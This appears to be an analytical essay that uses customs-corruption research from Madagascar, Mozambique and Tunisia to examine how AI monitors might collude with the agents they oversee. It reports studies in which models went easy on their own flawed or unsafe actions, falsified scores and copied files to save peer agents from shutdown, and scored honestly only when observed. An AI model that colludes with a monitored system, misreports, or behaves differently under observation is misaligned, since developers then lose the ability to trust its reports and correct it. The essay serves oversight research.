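# What customs corruption teaches about AI monitors that might collude with the systems they check

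## Customs inspection, AI monitoring and the problem of a complicit checker

Customs is the government service that collects duties and taxes on goods crossing a border. Its inspectors check what traders declare, and a trader who understates the value of a shipment pays less. The government therefore depends on its inspectors' honesty as much as on their skill. An inspector colluding with a trader can approve a false declaration, and the file will look the same as one for an accurate declaration.

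AI developers have recently run into a similar problem. Many now use one AI model to monitor another, mostly to oversee agents, which are models that carry out tasks through actions such as running commands or editing files. Even a capable monitor could, in principle, let through something it should report. Customs services have long tried to make that kind of complicity difficult, for instance by assigning inspectors at random or moving them between posts, and economists have measured the effects of some of these designs. For AI, the questions are which designs resist collusion between a checker and the party it checks, and when an AI model differs too much from a customs inspector for the lesson to hold.

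### One shipment through customs

Suppose a firm in Madagascar imports a container of shoes through Toamasina, the country's main port. Few ports have such a full public record, because *Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021) uses Toamasina's customs data from 2015 to 2018 and describes each step of the process.

The firm will probably never deal with customs itself. It hires a broker, a licensed agent who handles the documents and customs for the importer, and it most likely uses the same broker every time. The broker registers a declaration in a computer system called ASYCUDA. The declaration states the shipment's contents, value and origin, which customs uses to calculate the duty. The United Nations' trade and development body built ASYCUDA, and customs agencies in more than 100 countries have adopted it, so much of what follows would be similar at other ports.

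An outside contractor, GasyNet, then gives the declaration a risk score from 1 to 9 and recommends a channel. In the yellow channel, the inspector checks only the documents. In the red channel, the inspector should also examine the cargo. Some goods go through a blue channel without inspection. For a very small number of high-risk declarations with doubtful prices, GasyNet also sends a report on what the goods are probably worth.

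At about the same moment, ASYCUDA assigns the inspector, the customs officer who will check the declaration and set the tax due. Under the official rule, a new declaration goes to the logged-in inspector with the fewest files waiting. Faster inspectors so get more work, but neither the broker nor the inspector should be able to choose the other.

The inspector reads the documents, the risk analysis and the results of any physical examination, then decides whether to correct the declared value, quantity, product category or origin. The inspector also records any fraud and sets the tax and penalties. The importer or broker pays, and the goods leave the port.

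A good deal of this depends on somebody's judgment. The inspector can overrule the recommended channel. The port manager can reassign a declaration to another inspector, a power intended for when someone is ill or absent. In Toamasina this happened to 6 percent of declarations. Most importantly, the inspector decides what to believe about price. A scale can weigh the shoes, but no instrument shows what the importer paid for them, and about two-thirds of the fraud in Madagascar's official records consisted of understated value. Officers in other countries have had even more discretion. In Bolivia, according to the World Bank's *Corruption in Customs*, officials chose consignments for physical inspection without objective criteria. Software also cannot remove all contact between the two sides, since an officer and a broker's agent still meet during inspections, sometimes at a small office or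 on a night shift where the officer works alone.

Trade taxes commonly supply 30 to 50 percent of tax revenue in low-income countries, the World Bank reports, and in Madagascar the share was 48 percent in 2019. Chalendard and colleagues count an average of 16 inspectors a year at Toamasina. Each earned roughly $11,000 a year and oversaw about $17 million in revenue, or 1.3 percent of all the taxes Madagascar collected. A few dishonest inspectors can therefore noticeably reduce the national budget. A separate World Bank account of Malagasy customs describes collusion between inspectors, importers and brokers as widespread.

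### One action through an AI monitor

An AI monitor is a model that reads another model's actions, outputs or reasoning and reports misconduct. Such monitoring is now common, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The monitor may read the agent's tool calls (the commands and requests through which it acts on a computer), its chain of thought (the text in which it works through a problem before acting), or both. It returns a score or a flag, which then needs a response. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) names automated safeguards and human review as the possible responses.

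Some monitors read the record only after the agent has acted. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how AI companies do this with the agents they use in-house. The monitor flags suspicious activity in transcripts, and human reviewers judge whether it is concerning and how to respond. Other monitors work while the agent is running. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one that follows a long session as a whole, rather than one action at a time, and can pause the session and alert the user. Companies also use checks in layers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four, in order: probes of a model's internal activations, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and people.

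Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from the company's incident log involving Claude Code, its programming agent. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code repository. The agent prepared a command that would have deleted branches from the remote server, though the user may have meant only local copies.

Under auto mode, the agent can read files, or edit those inside the project folder, without a check, but a command like this one goes to the monitor, which runs on another of Anthropic's models. The monitor first answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. The command runs if the monitor allows it. Otherwise, the same model reviews the same material again and reasons in writing before it decides. It would block the deletion at this stage, because the request was vague and the damage permanent.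 The agent then receives the refusal with a reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and consults the user.

This is quite similar to the coloured channels at Toamasina. The safest actions get no check, most others get a light one, and the few that look bad get an intensive one. Anthropic also withholds from the monitor everything the agent writes in its own words and the results its tools return, so that the agent cannot persuade the monitor to make a bad decision. The port has no equivalent of this, and an inspector can hardly avoid hearing the broker's side.

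One reason to give this job to a model is that people may not check requests carefully. Claude Code used to ask its users to approve such steps themselves, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests. To test how closely people read the requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time, while the monitor blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after fifty or more earlier requests, while the monitor's rate stayed flat. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than an engineer working on a live database, but a similar decline seems plausible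 for anyone who has to approve requests all day.

AI monitors are also needed because there is too much material for people to read. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated a 2026 attack by a swarm of AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that the agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long. METR's small team could not have read them all in any useful time, so it used AI, at a cost of roughly $400,000. Close reading is expensive even when AI does it, which is why auto mode writes out its reasoning only for actions that fail the first check. Hall and Thompson also ask how the investigators could know that their AI was reporting truthfully on the other AI.

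### Matching the roles

Economists describe customs with a principal-agent model. The principal is the party on whose behalf the checking is done, and the agent (in a different sense from an AI agent) is the person the principal relies on to do it.

| Part | At the border | In AI monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Government | Developer or deployer of the AI system |
| Checker | Inspector | AI monitor |
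| Party under check | Trader, usually through a broker | Monitored system: the AI model or agent |
| Evidence | Declaration, risk score, sometimes the cargo | Actions, outputs, sometimes the reasoning |
| Checker's powers | Correct the value, record fraud, set tax and penalties | Flag, block, pause or pass to a person |

The analogy is imperfect. Brokers matter a great deal at the border because they meet the same inspectors repeatedly, but an AI agent usually has no broker. A bigger difference is that a developer often produces both the monitor and the system it watches, while a government hires its inspectors but does not produce the traders. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) note in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that monitors are often built from the developers' own internal models, and that monitors are now the main oversight of agents working inside these companies. The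 closest parallel at Toamasina is that many brokers are former customs officials or deliberately recruit them.

The model also assumes that the principal wants honest checking. The World Bank raises two objections. A customs service may answer to several principals who want different things, and the principal may be corrupt too. A milder form of the first objection applies to AI developers, who want to catch misconduct but also want a product that does not keep interrupting people. Anthropic publishes figures for this trade-off. Adding the second, slower check cut wrongful blocks on ordinary internal use from 8.5 to 0.4 percent. On a small set of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, it also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6 to 17 percent. The company chose to accept those extra misses, which did not result from collusion.

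### When a miss is collusion

A checker colludes when it recognises a violation and reports that there is none. Suppose the importer declares half of what it paid for the shoes, and the inspector clears them. If the inspector believed a well-forged invoice, that is an error. If the inspector signed the file without reading it, that is laziness rather than collusion, because the inspector did not know of a violation to hide. The inspector colluded only if they saw that the price was false and cleared the shoes anyway.

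An AI agent and its monitor can also miss the same violation without colluding, because they share weaknesses, which is called correlated failure. If the agent fails to detect that a command will expose private data, a monitor built from the same model may well fail to detect it too. The agent then runs the command and the monitor approves it, which can look like collusion from the outside.

All of these produce the same result, a violation with a clean report attached, so telling them apart takes other evidence. A randomised trial in Madagascar by Chalendard, Duhaut and colleagues (2020) shows one way to get it. If fraud gets through only because inspectors lack information, better information should stop it. In the trial, better information helped to curb fraud, but corruption appeared to weaken the effect, so lack of information was at most part of the problem.

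An AI monitor's written reasoning seems to offer more direct evidence of why it let an action through. Anthropic examined cases in which its monitor had let a dangerous action through. In most of them, the monitor had correctly identified the danger, such as a deletion or an overwrite of shared code, but had wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. These explanations suggest error, but they are weaker evidence than they appear, because a colluding monitor could have written the same justification.

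Error and complicity need different remedies. Training or a more capable model will reduce errors, and a monitor from a different developer may not share the agent's blind spots. These remedies do little about a checker that detects a violation and deliberately doesn't report it. Extra skill could even make such a checker more dangerous, because it would be better at picking violations it can pass without being caught. monika_j and Hobbhahn therefore list a monitor's capability and its trustworthiness as separate claims for an outside evaluator to test.

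Collusion at the border usually involves a bribe, but not every bribe is collusive. *Corruption and firm behavior* (Sequeira and Djankov, 2013) distinguishes "collusive" corruption, which lowers a firm's costs, from "coercive" corruption, which raises them. Suppose the tax due on the shoes is $10,000. In a collusive bribe, the inspector might accept a false price that cuts the tax to $4,000 in return for $2,000. The trader then saves $4,000 and the inspector gains $2,000, while the treasury loses $6,000. In a coercive bribe, the trader might declare the shoes honestly and the inspector demand $500 to release them. The trader then pays $10,500, and the treasury still gets its full $10,000.

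A trader coerced into paying a bribe has good reason to complain or go elsewhere. IGC's *Doing business with corruption* describes South African firms that seemed to prefer doubling their transport costs to using a port where they risked being coerced. Collusive bribes are harder to detect because both parties want to keep them quiet. They are also more typical. U4's *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption* describes the standard case in customs as a client paying an official not to enforce the law.

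Only collusive corruption has an obvious counterpart in AI monitoring, where the monitor and the system it checks would act together against the developer's interest. It is hard to see what a monitor would extort from an agent. Collusion, as defined here, does not require a payment. The World Bank describes customs officers whose relatives and home communities expect them to use their position to help. An officer who knowingly clears a cousin's undervalued container without taking a bribe is colluding just as much as one who takes cash.

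## How an inspector and a trader reach a corrupt agreement

The importer of the shoes and the inspector would both profit from a false price that cut the tax from $10,000 to $4,000. But they can't arrange this like an ordinary sale, because no court will enforce the deal, a payment can become evidence against both of them, and whoever raises the subject first may be talking to someone honest.

A corrupt deal needs four things:

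- a gain to share, which here is the $6,000 of unpaid tax;
- a way to pay the inspector;
- trust that the other side will deliver;
- a low risk of exposure.

If one of them is missing, the deal should fail, or at least shrink.

The gain from a corrupt agreement depends heavily on the tax rate. *Corruption Dynamics in International Trade* (Leone, Grubman and Mbarek, 2022) describes a Tunisian businessman who imported mopeds until his competitors undercut him with prices they could afford only by bribing their way out of tax. He switched to pool chemicals, which carry no tariff, so that his competitors would have no tax to evade. Sequeira and Djankov estimate that moving from a 2.5 percent tariff to a 20 percent tariff made a bribe 18 percent more likely at the port of Maputo in Mozambique.

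Tirole points out in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985) that a principal may notice money changing hands and use it as proof, so hidden rewards inside organisations mostly take the form of favours. A defence contractor gives a job to the civil servant who used to oversee it, and can always say that it hired the person for their talent. Workers reward a lenient foreman by not striking or complaining. At some ports, though, people rarely disguise bribes in these ways. Among about 1,300 shipments through Maputo and its South African rival, Durban, Sequeira and Djankov recorded only four gifts in kind, each a couple of bottles of whisky. The usual bribe was money, which the broker paid and charged to the client.

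Trust can come from repeated dealings, since a trader who will need the same inspector next month has a reason to keep a promise. The trader also finds out at once whether the inspector kept their side of the deal, because the inspector either accepts the false price or rejects it. The government can't test an inspector's loyalty as quickly, which Tirole gives as one reason supervisors tend to side with the people below them. Shared guilt also builds trust, because once both sides have taken part in tax evasion, neither can easily expose the other.

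The official and the trader risk exposure even before anyone pays, because they have to agree on a price. To price faster clearance, the official must spend time asking questions to find out how urgently the firm needs its goods. Tax evasion is much easier to price, because the official can use the tariff schedule to estimate what the trader stands to save. Sequeira and Djankov think this is partly why tax evasion was probably the most profitable thing an official in Maputo could sell.

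### Bribes in Maputo and Durban

Sequeira and Djankov are among the few researchers with records of individual bribes. They grouped established brokers by size, age and reputation for corruption, then recruited eight at random from these groups. Each broker recorded every third shipment, noting the cargo, any bribe, who received it and what it was for. Recording ran from March 2007 to July 2008, according to an earlier version of the study, *An Empirical Study of Corruption in Ports* (2010).

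| | Maputo | Durban |
|---|---|---|
| Shipments with a bribe | 53% | 36% |
| Average bribe | $275 | $95 |
| Average bribe relative to official port costs | 129% | 32% |
| Main recipients | Customs officials (80%) | Document clerks (39%), security agents (24%) |
| How brokers filed customs papers | In person | Online |
| Free storage at the port | 21 days | 3 days |

The last two rows largely explain the others. In Maputo, brokers handed their papers in person to customs officials, who could see everything about a shipment, dispute its price or category, and threaten a physical inspection that would hold it for up to four days. The officials could also forgive tax, and tax evasion was the most common reason for a bribe, at 41 percent.

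In Durban, brokers filed customs papers online before the cargo arrived, so they rarely met customs officials. There is no sign that high-tariff goods were more likely to attract bribes there. The bribes were mostly coercive and went to dock staff, who could not waive taxes but could make a shipment more expensive. Cargo could stay on the general docks free for three days, after which it had to move to a costly depot. Dock staff would claim that the docks were congested and threaten to move the cargo early, and neither the broker nor the client could check the claim. Doubling a shipment's expected storage cost from the average raised the probability of a bribe by 30 percent.

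Customs officials in Maputo took two kinds of bribe, depending on the customer. Mozambican importers paid them to evade tax. South African firms using the port owed no duty in Mozambique, but they had to leave a refundable deposit while their cargo crossed the country, in case somebody diverted it and sold it there. The deposit depended on the tariff that Mozambique would have charged, and officials threatened to inflate the deposit by disputing the value or size of the shipment. These firms paid bribes just to be charged the correct deposit.

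Firms reacted very differently to the two. South African firms whose goods were exposed to coercive bribes at Maputo were willing to send them an average of 319 kilometres farther to avoid the port. In regions where road transport to Maputo cost 57 percent less than to Durban, 46 percent of the firms surveyed used Durban anyway. The detour typically cost three to four times as much as the bribe, which is hard to explain if firms were only comparing prices.

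Sequeira and Djankov suspect that uncertainty was the real deterrent. Bribes in Maputo varied widely, and a firm could not tell whether a broker who asked for more money at the last minute needed it for an official. This seems plausible, but they could not firmly establish the firms' motive, and the estimates of port choice are based on fewer than 80 firms.

Mozambican importers who evaded tax had no such reason to leave. The treasury lost as much as it would have from a five-percentage-point cut in the average tariff rate.

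Officials and brokers could collude without knowing each other well. Customs moved its officials often, sometimes after six weeks. Brokers asked about 94 shipments in Maputo reported dealing frequently with the same official in fewer than 20 percent of cases. Shared guilt and a well-known routine were probably enough to make the deals work. The brokers saw bribes as a normal payment made for the client and felt little responsibility for them.

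For 800 shipments, the researchers randomly varied whether a local observer, who looked like an ordinary clerk, accompanied the broker. Brokers recorded about 15 percent fewer bribes when an observer was present, and the bribes were smaller. The effect was weaker when the bribe was for tax evasion. The observers thought their presence had stopped some deals. If they were right, even a modest risk of exposure deters some bribery, but it works least well on collusion. The 2010 version of the study reported no significant difference between observed and unobserved shipments, so the result needs some caution.

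Mozambique later tried to reduce contact between the two sides. According to LSE's *Investigating and tackling corruption in African ports*, Sequeira presented the findings to senior customs officials in 2010, and the government then sped up work on an online filing system, which it launched in Maputo in 2012. LSE gives no figures for bribery after the change. Durban's experience suggests that online filing can keep customs officials and brokers apart, though dock workers there still demanded money.

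### Repeated dealings in Tunisia

The Maputo study could not show how a relationship between one official and one broker developed. Leone and colleagues tried to show this in Tunisia. They recruited 18 people who worked as brokers, whom they call traders. The traders filled in a survey soon after each shipment cleared, and reported on 1,968 shipments in total between November 2019 and June 2021.

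The traders received payment for each survey. To make reporting safer, they used car brands as code names, and a think tank in the Tunisian president's office gave them a letter that offered some legal protection in practice.

In Tunisia, two officials normally handle each shipment. One is mainly responsible for clearing it, and the other reviews that work. The main results come from 774 shipments in the first half of 2021, after the researchers had improved the survey. They counted each official's part in a shipment as a separate transaction. Bribes were paid in 57 percent of transactions, and the median bribe was $540. The tax owed averaged $8,853 per shipment, and the tax paid averaged $7,651. On average, 13 percent of the tax owed went unpaid.

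| | No tax evaded | Tax evaded |
|---|---|---|
| No bribe | 42.5% | 0.2% |
| Bribe | 4.1% | 53.3% |

Around 95 percent of transactions were either honest or collusive, and very few looked coercive. When traders explained why they had paid, more than 60 percent said the official would let them evade a tax or a rule, while fewer than 5 percent said they feared punishment if they refused. Shipments took about as long to clear with a bribe as without one, so officials do not seem to have used delays to extort money. Leone and colleagues estimate that bribery costs the Tunisian government 0.7 percent of GDP, or about $80 per citizen, after allowing for the trade that would disappear if everyone paid in full.

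In Tunisia, a computer randomly assigns customs officials to shipments. It draws from a limited pool, so the same officials and traders keep meeting, and the median pair had already worked together 13 times. The random draw mainly helped the researchers estimate the effect of an extra meeting, because traders did not choose their officials and some pairs had met more often than others partly by luck.

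Each earlier meeting between a trader and the official with the main responsibility reduced both the tax paid and the bribe by about 0.8 percent. It also made the trader slightly more likely to describe the relationship as especially friendly, but it did not noticeably change the likelihood of a bribe. These results suggest that longer relationships lead to more evasion and smaller bribes, rather than more frequent bribery.

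By contrast, bribes to the reviewers rose by about 1 percent with each earlier meeting, with no detectable change in the tax paid. A second official who checks the first one's work may therefore become another person to bribe.

In lanes with lighter checks than the red lane, each earlier meeting with the main official cut the bribe by about 3.7 percent. In the red lane, each meeting cut it by only about 0.8 percent. Close inspection seems to weaken the effect of a friendly relationship on the bribe.

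These estimates warrant caution. The vast majority of the data came from ten traders. The researchers called people at random from an official register, but much of the contact information was out of date and most Tunisian traders work without registration, so they also asked established traders to recruit colleagues. People who agree to report their own bribes may not be typical. Most participants did admit to paying at least some bribes, which suggests they were not hiding everything.

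The tax result has a more serious problem. Leone and colleagues controlled for the amount of tax owed, but when they entered that amount as a logarithm, which compares shipments in proportional terms, the effect of earlier meetings on tax paid disappeared. This looks worrying because evasion is the gap between what a shipment owes and what it pays, though they consider it harmless. If pairs who had met more often happened to handle shipments that owed slightly less tax, both the tax paid and the bribe could fall by similar percentages without any change in the relationship. The finding that trust increases evasion is therefore plausible but fragile.

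### How trust can raise evasion and lower the bribe

Leone and colleagues use a bargaining model to explain why officials would accept less money for helping with more evasion. In the model, both sides care about risk as well as money.

Let E be the tax evaded and b the bribe. The trader gains E, pays b and bears a risk cost of αE². The official receives b and bears a risk cost of βE². The numbers α and β show how risky the deal is for each side, and because E is squared, a large evasion is disproportionately dangerous. What the two can gain together is

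E − (α + β)E².

The bribe does not appear here, since it only moves money from one to the other. The two sides first choose the amount of evasion that makes this joint gain as large as possible:

E = 1 / (2(α + β)).

They then set the bribe so that each ends up with half of the joint gain, after counting risk:

b = (α + 3β) / (8(α + β)²).

In the model, trust lowers α and β. For example, α might be 0.02 and β 0.005 when a trader and an official first meet, then fall to 0.019 and 0.001 after several deals.

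| | First deal | After trust has grown |
|---|---|---|
| Tax evaded | 20 | 25 |
| Bribe | 7 | 6.9 |
| Trader's risk cost | 8 | 11.9 |
| Official's risk cost | 2 | 0.6 |
| Net gain to each side | 5 | 6.25 |

The official takes a slightly smaller bribe but is still better off, because the deal has become much safer for the official. The trader now carries nearly all the risk and keeps more of the money in return. Roughly speaking, the bribe falls when the trader already bears most of the risk and the official's risk then drops much faster than the trader's. Leone and colleagues interpret their estimates to mean that the main official's risk falls more slowly than the trader's, but their formula requires the opposite.

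Bribes can fall because inspectors and traders have come to trust each other, so a government can't assume that falling bribes mean less corruption. Unpaid tax is a better measure of the damage, but it is much harder to observe.

The model is limited because it treats each deal as a single bargain and takes trust as given, so nobody behaves well today to protect future business. In the model, the amount evaded also does not depend on the tax owed, which does not fit well with the evidence from Maputo that high tariffs attract more bribes.

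The model also cannot explain why some bribes are so small. It predicts that the bribe always lies between a quarter and three quarters of the evaded tax. The Tunisian averages fit this range, since they imply that the two officials together received a little over 60 percent of the evaded tax. In Maputo, however, bribes for tax evasion often came to only 0.2 percent of the duty owed. Officials there must have had a much weaker bargaining position than an equal split implies, or sold evasion so routinely that the price bore little relation to its value.

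### What it costs to outbid the trader

If the inspector and the trader can share a gain, the government can try to offer the inspector something better. Tirole's 1986 theory shows how much better the offer has to be.

The theory has a principal (the government), a supervisor (the inspector) and an agent (the trader). If nobody could make secret payments, the principal could get honest reports cheaply by paying the supervisor a flat salary, because a supervisor who earns the same whatever they report has no reason to lie. Secret payments give the supervisor a reason. In Tirole's example, an engineer samples a worker's output and reports how many pieces are faulty. If faulty pieces cost the worker money, the worker will give up part of that money for a clean report. An engineer on a flat salary loses nothing by agreeing, so even a small favour may be enough.

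*Jean Tirole* (2014), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to his Nobel prize in economics, describes a remedy for collusion between a regulator and the firm it oversees. A higher authority can pay the regulator for revealing information that the firm would rather hide. The firm can still buy the regulator's silence by offering at least as much as the authority pays.

A bribe can also lose some of its value before it reaches the recipient, because a secret payment often has to take the form of a favour or pass through other people. To prevent collusion, the reward for an honest report must then be at least what the other side would pay for silence, minus the value lost in paying secretly.

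In the shoe example, the agreed bribe might be only $2,000, but the trader would pay up to $6,000 to keep the false price. If the government offered the inspector $2,500 for exposing it, the trader could raise the bribe to $3,000 and still save $3,000. If the inspector receives the full value of any cash bribe, the reward would have to reach $6,000 to prevent a deal, which is all the extra tax that an honest report brings in.

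Now suppose the trader can pay only in favours, and each dollar spent on them is worth 70 cents to the inspector. The trader's best offer is then worth $4,200. A reward of that size is enough to keep the inspector honest, and the government keeps $1,800. Making secret payments more awkward therefore also reduces the reward the government has to pay. Even so, $4,200 for one container is more than a third of what an inspector at Toamasina earned in a year.

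Fining the trader does not solve the problem. A $3,000 fine for a false declaration brings in more money when the inspector reports the declaration, but it also raises the most the trader would pay for the inspector's silence from $6,000 to $9,000.

The committee's version also assumes that the evidence is verifiable, meaning the regulator can hide it but cannot make it up. That is a strong assumption at a border, where an inspector may have wide discretion in valuing a shipment. If the government rewards inspectors for finding undervalued goods and cannot check the findings, some inspectors will accuse honest traders, and the reward would replace collusion with something closer to extortion.

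Another approach is to reduce the gain from bribery. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains that an authority may give a regulated firm weaker incentives to cut its costs, because the firm then has less profit to protect and less reason to bribe. The closest equivalent at a border is a lower tariff, which should reduce bribery, but the government gives up some of the revenue that inspection was supposed to protect.

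### Which need each design attacks

Tirole suggests several cheaper remedies, most of which target the relationship between supervisors and the people they supervise rather than the price. An organisation can move supervisors before they become close to those people, or bring in outside auditors who have no lasting relationship with them. It can also replace a supervisor's judgment with fixed rules, but this ignores what the supervisor knows. Customs services have tried versions of most of these, along with methods that raise the risk of exposure.

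| Design | What it mainly attacks | How it is supposed to work |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical detection | Low risk of exposure | Unusual pairings of inspector and broker show up in the records |
| Random assignment | Trust | The trader cannot arrange in advance to get a friendly inspector |
| Rotation | Trust | The relationship ends before it becomes dependable |
| Outside inspection | Trust and a way to pay | The trader has to find and pay a stranger, often in another country |
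| Wide coverage | The gain | Evasion has fewer unchecked channels to move into |
| Rewards for honest reports | The gain | The inspector earns more by reporting than by keeping quiet |
| Planted tests | Trust and low risk of exposure | Any offer might come from the government |

Few of these designs target payment directly. Practically all governments forbid officials to take money from traders, but favours such as a job for a cousin or a position after retirement are much harder to police. Tirole thought that moving supervisors fairly often to oversee different people was a step towards controlling such favours, since an implicit promise is worth less when the two sides will soon part.

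## How an AI monitor could side with the system it checks without a bribe

To collude, a customs inspector and a trader need a gain to share, a way to pay, trust and a low risk of exposure. An AI monitor and the agent it checks would find some of these hard to get, but they may be able to collude without them.

Payment looks like the biggest obstacle to collusion. An AI agent normally has no money, and a monitor has no relatives who need jobs. The agent could offer help with a later task, but a monitor that starts each review with no memory of the last one could never collect. The lack of memory also makes trust difficult, because the monitor meets every agent for the first time, while officials and traders in Tunisia met repeatedly.

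The gain is less straightforward. An agent may gain from a false report because its action goes ahead or its work gets a better score, but it is not obvious what the monitor gets. At the border, the trader solves this by handing over part of the $6,000 in unpaid tax. Now suppose the inspector secretly owned the shoes. The inspector would clear the container without negotiating, taking a payment or relying on anyone to keep quiet. An AI monitor could be in a similar position if it favours the same outcomes as the agent, which is easy to imagine when a developer builds both from one model. ("Favours" here means only that the model's behaviour tends towards an outcome.)

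The government would also have to offer an inspector who owns the shoes a larger reward for honesty. In Tirole's calculation, the reward can be smaller because secret payments are awkward to make, but this inspector keeps the full $6,000 without any payment.

If the monitor and the system make no deal, the principal has no bribe to trace and perhaps no messages to read. It can still check the monitor's reports against cases where it knows the truth, so a monitor that knowingly hides violations runs some risk of exposure, though one that simply overlooks them isn't hiding anything.

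An AI monitor could therefore wrongly clear an agent in at least three ways. It might share the agent's dispositions, and so favour or excuse the same conduct. It might communicate and coordinate with the agent. Or the two might miss the same violation because their failures are correlated.

| Need | Shared dispositions | Communication | Correlated failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain to share | The monitor favours the outcome, so nobody has to divide anything | Usually a common aim | None |
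| Way to pay | None | Possible, but a common aim may be enough | None |
| Trust | None | Some | None |
| Low risk of exposure | Matters if the monitor knows what it is hiding | Matters, because messages can leave a record | Irrelevant |

Only communication looks much like the bargaining in Maputo. Correlated failure is not collusion at all, but the developer receives the same clean report.

Researchers who study how to control AI systems often instruct a model to play a colluding monitor. This shows what the model can do but gives little evidence of what it tends to do. That evidence has to come from models that nobody told or trained to collude, and researchers have gathered a fair amount since 2025.

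### Models that review their own work

The simplest case of a shared disposition is a model that checks its own actions, as programming agents often do before they submit code. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI by having them rate the same action in different settings. In one, the action appeared in a fresh conversation as material from a user. In another, it appeared as something the model itself had just produced. Any difference in the rating therefore had to come from the presentation.

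The models were more lenient when the action seemed to be their own. In one task, they wrote patches for real software problems, and automated tests established which patches worked. When a model rated patches in a fresh conversation, a randomly chosen working patch would outscore a randomly chosen broken one about 99 percent of the time. That fell to 92 percent when the model rated its patch in the next turn of the same conversation, and to 89 percent when it wrote and rated the patch in a single response. The drop came mostly from inflated ratings for broken patches.

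The effect could be much larger when security was at stake. In one setting, models became five times more likely to approve a patch with a security flaw. In a simulation involving confidential documents, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak's risk at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Models sometimes judged their own actions more harshly instead, but this was five to ten times less common. Letting models reason more did not reliably help.

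The same model detected the danger when shown the action in a fresh conversation, so a blind spot can't explain this failure. The failure also isn't clearly collusion, because nothing shows that the model recognised the danger and then hid it. The presentation may have kept the model from recognising it. Khullar and colleagues call such failures "collusion-like" and doubt that they have the same causes as deliberate collusion. They did not train or instruct the models to be lenient.

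The result is fairly reassuring for most monitors. A developer can largely avoid the bias by moving the action into a fresh conversation, and telling a model that it wrote a patch barely changed the rating. In the coding tasks, the bias also shrank or vanished when a model rated another model's work. But the experiments were short and simple, so they do not show what happens over a session lasting many hours.

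Developers who let an agent review itself can overestimate how reliable its reviews are. They usually test such a reviewer on a fixed set of examples, many of them written by other models or by people. In the coding task, the reviewer scored 99 percent on another model's patches but only 89 percent on its own. A developer would see the first figure and then deploy the reviewer to check its own work.

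### Models that protect other models

Even if a separate monitor isn't influenced by its own earlier actions, it may still go easy on the agent for the agent's sake. Potter and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* by giving eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, tasks in which following instructions would lead to another AI agent being shut down.

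In one of these tasks, the model's role is close to an inspector's. The model had to score 20 pieces of another agent's work and write a report. *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, which describes the same experiment, explains that a company policy document set a minimum score, 80 for factual questions, and stated that any agent below it would be shut down. The experimenters made the agent's work bad enough to fail, so an honest report would lead to its shutdown.

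Before scoring, the model read a record of its past dealings with the agent, including a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. In other tasks, the model could interfere in different ways, such as switching off the shutdown setting or copying the agent's files to another server when told to leave them behind.

All eight models protected the other agent in some way, at rates of up to 99 percent. They generally protected agents with a good record of cooperation more often, but even uncooperative agents got some protection. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), some models scored accurately when they appeared to be observed and falsified the scores when they did not, like an inspector who behaves well only when the manager is in the room.

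Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, told Fortune that the prompt never mentioned protecting anyone. But the experimenters did create much of what made protection likely by having the models read about a past relationship and learn that a low score would be fatal. A monitor that checks whether a command might delete a database normally gets neither piece of information.

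*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a Second Look Fellowship replication, repeated the main experiments with five of the original eight models. The effects mostly went in the same direction as in the original study, but their sizes were less consistent. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original figures, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original researchers also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up, possibly because Google had changed the model.

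The replication's most useful addition was to replace the AI agent with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. Across four models, the human got about as much protection as the AI, so loyalty among AIs is an unlikely explanation. The models may avoid giving any grade that would seriously harm a colleague, in which case a monitor should be less likely to protect an agent when its report leads only to a blocked command. No one seems to have tested that directly.

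Whatever the cause, some of the models did seem to recognize what they were doing. In 99 percent of the transcripts where Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, protected a peer against its instructions, its reasoning acknowledged the conflict and then justified the choice. That fits the definition of collusion better than an innocent mistake would. However, the analysis seems to cover mainly file copying rather than false scores, and another AI model classified the transcripts. The two Claude models in the study sometimes openly refused the task on ethical grounds, which gets in the developer's way but at least lets the developer know.

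In the replication, larger models in the Qwen 3.5 family generally protected their peers less, although the decline was uneven. OLMo-3-7B is a small model whose developers published several stages of its training. Its combined rate of misconduct hardly changed from the first stage tested to the last (16.3 and 15.1 percentage points), but copying the peer's files fell from 9.1 points to 2.8, while behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7 to 5.0. If that happened in larger models too, developers might mistake better concealment for better conduct, but a single small model is weak evidence.

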